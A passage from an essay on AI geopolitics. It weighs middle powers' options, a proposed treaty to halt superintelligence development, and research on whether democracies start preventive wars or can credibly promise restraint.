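Europe's other source of leverage is its market of about 440 million people. American AI companies need foreign customers to pay for ever larger training runs, so the EU could demand guaranteed access to the best models in return for letting those companies sell in Europe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Leicht doubts that the EU could enforce anything more burdensome, because a developer could ask the US government to retaliate. The EU also needs unanimity for decisions on tax and foreign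 policy, so one member can block the rest, as Hungary did when it held up €18 billion of aid to Ukraine.

Researchers disagree about what middle powers should do instead. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, through which a country influences, develops and uses AI in its own interest. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, considers full independence unattainable and prefers partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. The research group Forethought advises middle powers not to build frontier models. It suggests investing instead in factories, robots and batteries, which powerful AI would need, and in a nuclear force that could survive an attack. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons, so the last suggestion is useful mainly to Britain,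 France and India.

### A proposal to stop superintelligence without the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety, make a much more ambitious proposal in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. They argue that a middle power is otherwise left with a "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning the race. Britain and the UAE seem to be making a version of this bet. Even if the superpower did respect its ally's sovereignty, the ally would have had no control over whether the superpower's AI caused a catastrophe.

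Under the proposal, middle powers would sign a binding treaty and put pressure on everyone else to join:

1. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, and stop importing AI services from them.
2. A country that pursued dangerous research outside an inspection system would face heavier penalties at each stage, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation.
3. All members would impose each penalty together, so that any retaliation fell on the whole group.
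4. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. The EU has about 17% of the output but about 5% of the people. India has about 18% of the people and roughly 4% of the output, so the EU and India together would just pass both thresholds. Without India or China, the EU would need a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Japan. India's decision on whether to join would therefore matter a great deal, and nothing in its policy so far suggests it wants to give up AI trade with the United States.

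Leicht credits the proposal with being honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but considers it politically impossible because governments could not back out gradually and each would gain by defecting. In a hypothetical example, ten members each value preventing superintelligence at 100, and each raises the chance of success by two percentage points. Together they raise it by 20 points, which is worth 20 to each of them. Membership costs each country 3 in lost trade, and the United States offers 1 to any that leaves. A country that leaves while the others stay loses 2 and gains 4, so all ten are tempted to leave. A penalty of more than 2 for leaving would hold the group together, but members would have to be willing to impose it on one another.

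The legal claim in the last step is also weak, because attacking an unfinished research project would normally be preventive war, which is usually illegal. The treaty's members could agree to define such research as an attack, but the United States and China would not have to accept that definition.

The proposal also has a timing problem, which Conjecture and ControlAI partly acknowledge. They expect trade pressure to work best early, and think that even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. But early on, most governments are also least convinced of the danger and least willing to make sacrifices to prevent it.

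Scher and colleagues would instead have the United States and China lead their treaty, because no agreement on AI can work without them, and would keep the governing council small so that it could act quickly. Conjecture and ControlAI present their plan as a way to bring the superpowers into an inspection system of that kind. According to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, Elbridge Colby of the Pentagon dismissed the general idea of middle powers acting together, writing in July 2026 that they had no coherent basis for alignment. He may be right, but if position in the race explains the difference, we would also expect an official of the leading country to say so.

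### Whether democracies start preventive wars

Type of government might also affect how a country reacts when it expects to lose its lead. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. He argued that declining authoritarian states preferred such wars, while declining democracies accommodated the rising power, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. If he is right, it is reassuring that the country now ahead in AI is a democracy.

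One plausible reason for such a pattern is that an elected leader who loses a war is likely to lose office, while a successor bears the consequences of waiting. In the model of preventive war, this means a low discount factor, which makes waiting more attractive. Fearon suggests another reason in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013). A king who conquers territory gets more people to tax, but a citizen of a democracy usually gains nothing, because the new population needs public services too. Neighbouring kings know this about each other and arm themselves. This reasoning may not apply well to AI, because an elected government could profit from an AI monopoly by selling access to it, without conquering territory or providing services to a new population.

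In *Preventive War*, Levy calls Schweller's claim that democracies never start preventive wars too strong, as he had in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008). Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because Czechoslovakia was about to make the Egyptian army much stronger. Its later strikes on Iraqi and Syrian reactors were also preventive. In a paper for the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Scott Silverstone described the American war against Iraq in 2003 as the first real preventive war by a democracy and a direct challenge to the belief that democracies cannot start one. In 2025, Israel and the United States also attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

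All of these targets were much weaker than the United States, and none had nuclear weapons. Schweller expected public opinion to restrain democracies only against strong opponents, so these cases don't contradict the narrower version of his claim. Levy also finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states, though he thinks researchers still need to test this. If Schweller's narrower claim is right, an open American war against China over AI is unlikely.

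Schweller's finding is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because he counted only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and a cyberattack on a data centre might kill nobody. Voters also cannot punish a leader for an operation they never hear about. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation may not restrain governments much either. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that it did not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes if they thought the other side was likely to use the weapons aggressively.

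Limited democracies may be the most dangerous group, and a simple division between democracies and dictatorships also misses them. *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström) models leaders of full and limited democracies who risk losing power if they look weak against a foreign threat. Only the leader of a full democracy also loses support by attacking a country that was not hostile. Leaders of limited democracies therefore have a reason to be aggressive and less to restrain them. Records of conflicts from 1816 to 2000 fit the model, with limited democracies standing out as aggressive. This matters for AI because a full democracy could become a limited one if its leaders used AI to escape the control of courts and voters.

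Levy adds that a declining state is more likely to attack when only two powers dominate, because it has fewer strong allies to turn to. Two countries dominate frontier AI today, and this reason for attacking doesn't depend on their domestic politics.

### Whether openness makes promises credible

A rival would have less reason to attack early if the leading country could credibly promise not to abuse its power. Democracies might be better at making such promises because journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose a broken promise, and legislatures can write a promise into law. In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that leaders suffer politically at home when they back down from a public commitment, and that they probably suffer more in democracies.

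In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), however, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the historical cases behind this idea and found no good evidence that democracies' threats work better than those of other states. Both arguments are about threats, and a promise of restraint may be even harder to believe than a threat. Voters might punish a president who backs down from a rival, but they have less reason to punish one who enriches the country by breaking a promise to foreigners.

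Elections also change policy. The United States agreed to a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018 under a new president. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on sales of AI chips to much of the world, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration scrapped the limits four months later. The reversal helped European buyers but gave them little reason to rely on future American rules. An authoritarian leader who expects to rule for decades may keep a steadier policy, though no court could hold him to it and outsiders would find it harder to check whether he had kept his word.

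*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might reassure other governments if it got powerful AI well before they did. The options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave, using hardware that prevents AI from having certain abilities, and changing the rules on who may use the systems and who may take the country to war. Forethought likewise wants American superintelligence to refuse orders to crush middle powers. It also mentions putting American data centres where other countries could easily attack them, which would make a promise credible even to countries that don't trust the United States.

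Openness would help with some of these measures. Foreign diplomats can read an American law on war powers and follow the debate if Congress tries to repeal it. But they can't check whether a secret model obeys its published instructions, since even its developers can't reliably tell this from its weights. A democracy's promises are therefore most believable when breaking them would leave public evidence. Promises about its most capable military AI would be harder to believe, because that AI is likely to be among its best-kept secrets.

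### What so few cases can settle

Type of government explains how governments treat their own companies better than position in the race does. France, Britain and India encourage private developers even though they are behind in the race, while the Chinese and Russian governments and the Gulf monarchies keep theirs where the rulers can control them. The difference is one of degree, since elected governments also sometimes try to control their companies, as India's short-lived permission rule and the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic show. Elected governments differ mainly in that companies can resist them in court or in public and sometimes win.

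A government's position in the race explains what it says about sharing AI better than its type does. France, India, China and Russia all object to dominance by others. What governments do about it also depends on how much they trust their suppliers, and the actions of Britain and the UAE make little sense without taking that into account.

Seven governments are a very small sample for these conclusions. An explanation no better than guessing would still have a one in 16 chance of sorting at least six of the seven correctly into two groups. Among ten such explanations, there is almost an even chance that at least one would do this well. Wealth, size, nuclear weapons and alliance with Washington are other possible explanations. The governments also react to one another, so they are not seven separate tests.

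The most useful case would be an authoritarian government that leads in AI, but none does, so nobody knows whether one would guard its lead as Washington does or use it more aggressively. Watching one government's position in the race change would be a better test than comparing many governments at once. For example, if a Chinese company took the lead and Beijing still wanted China's best models to be open to everyone, that would be strong evidence against the explanation based on position.
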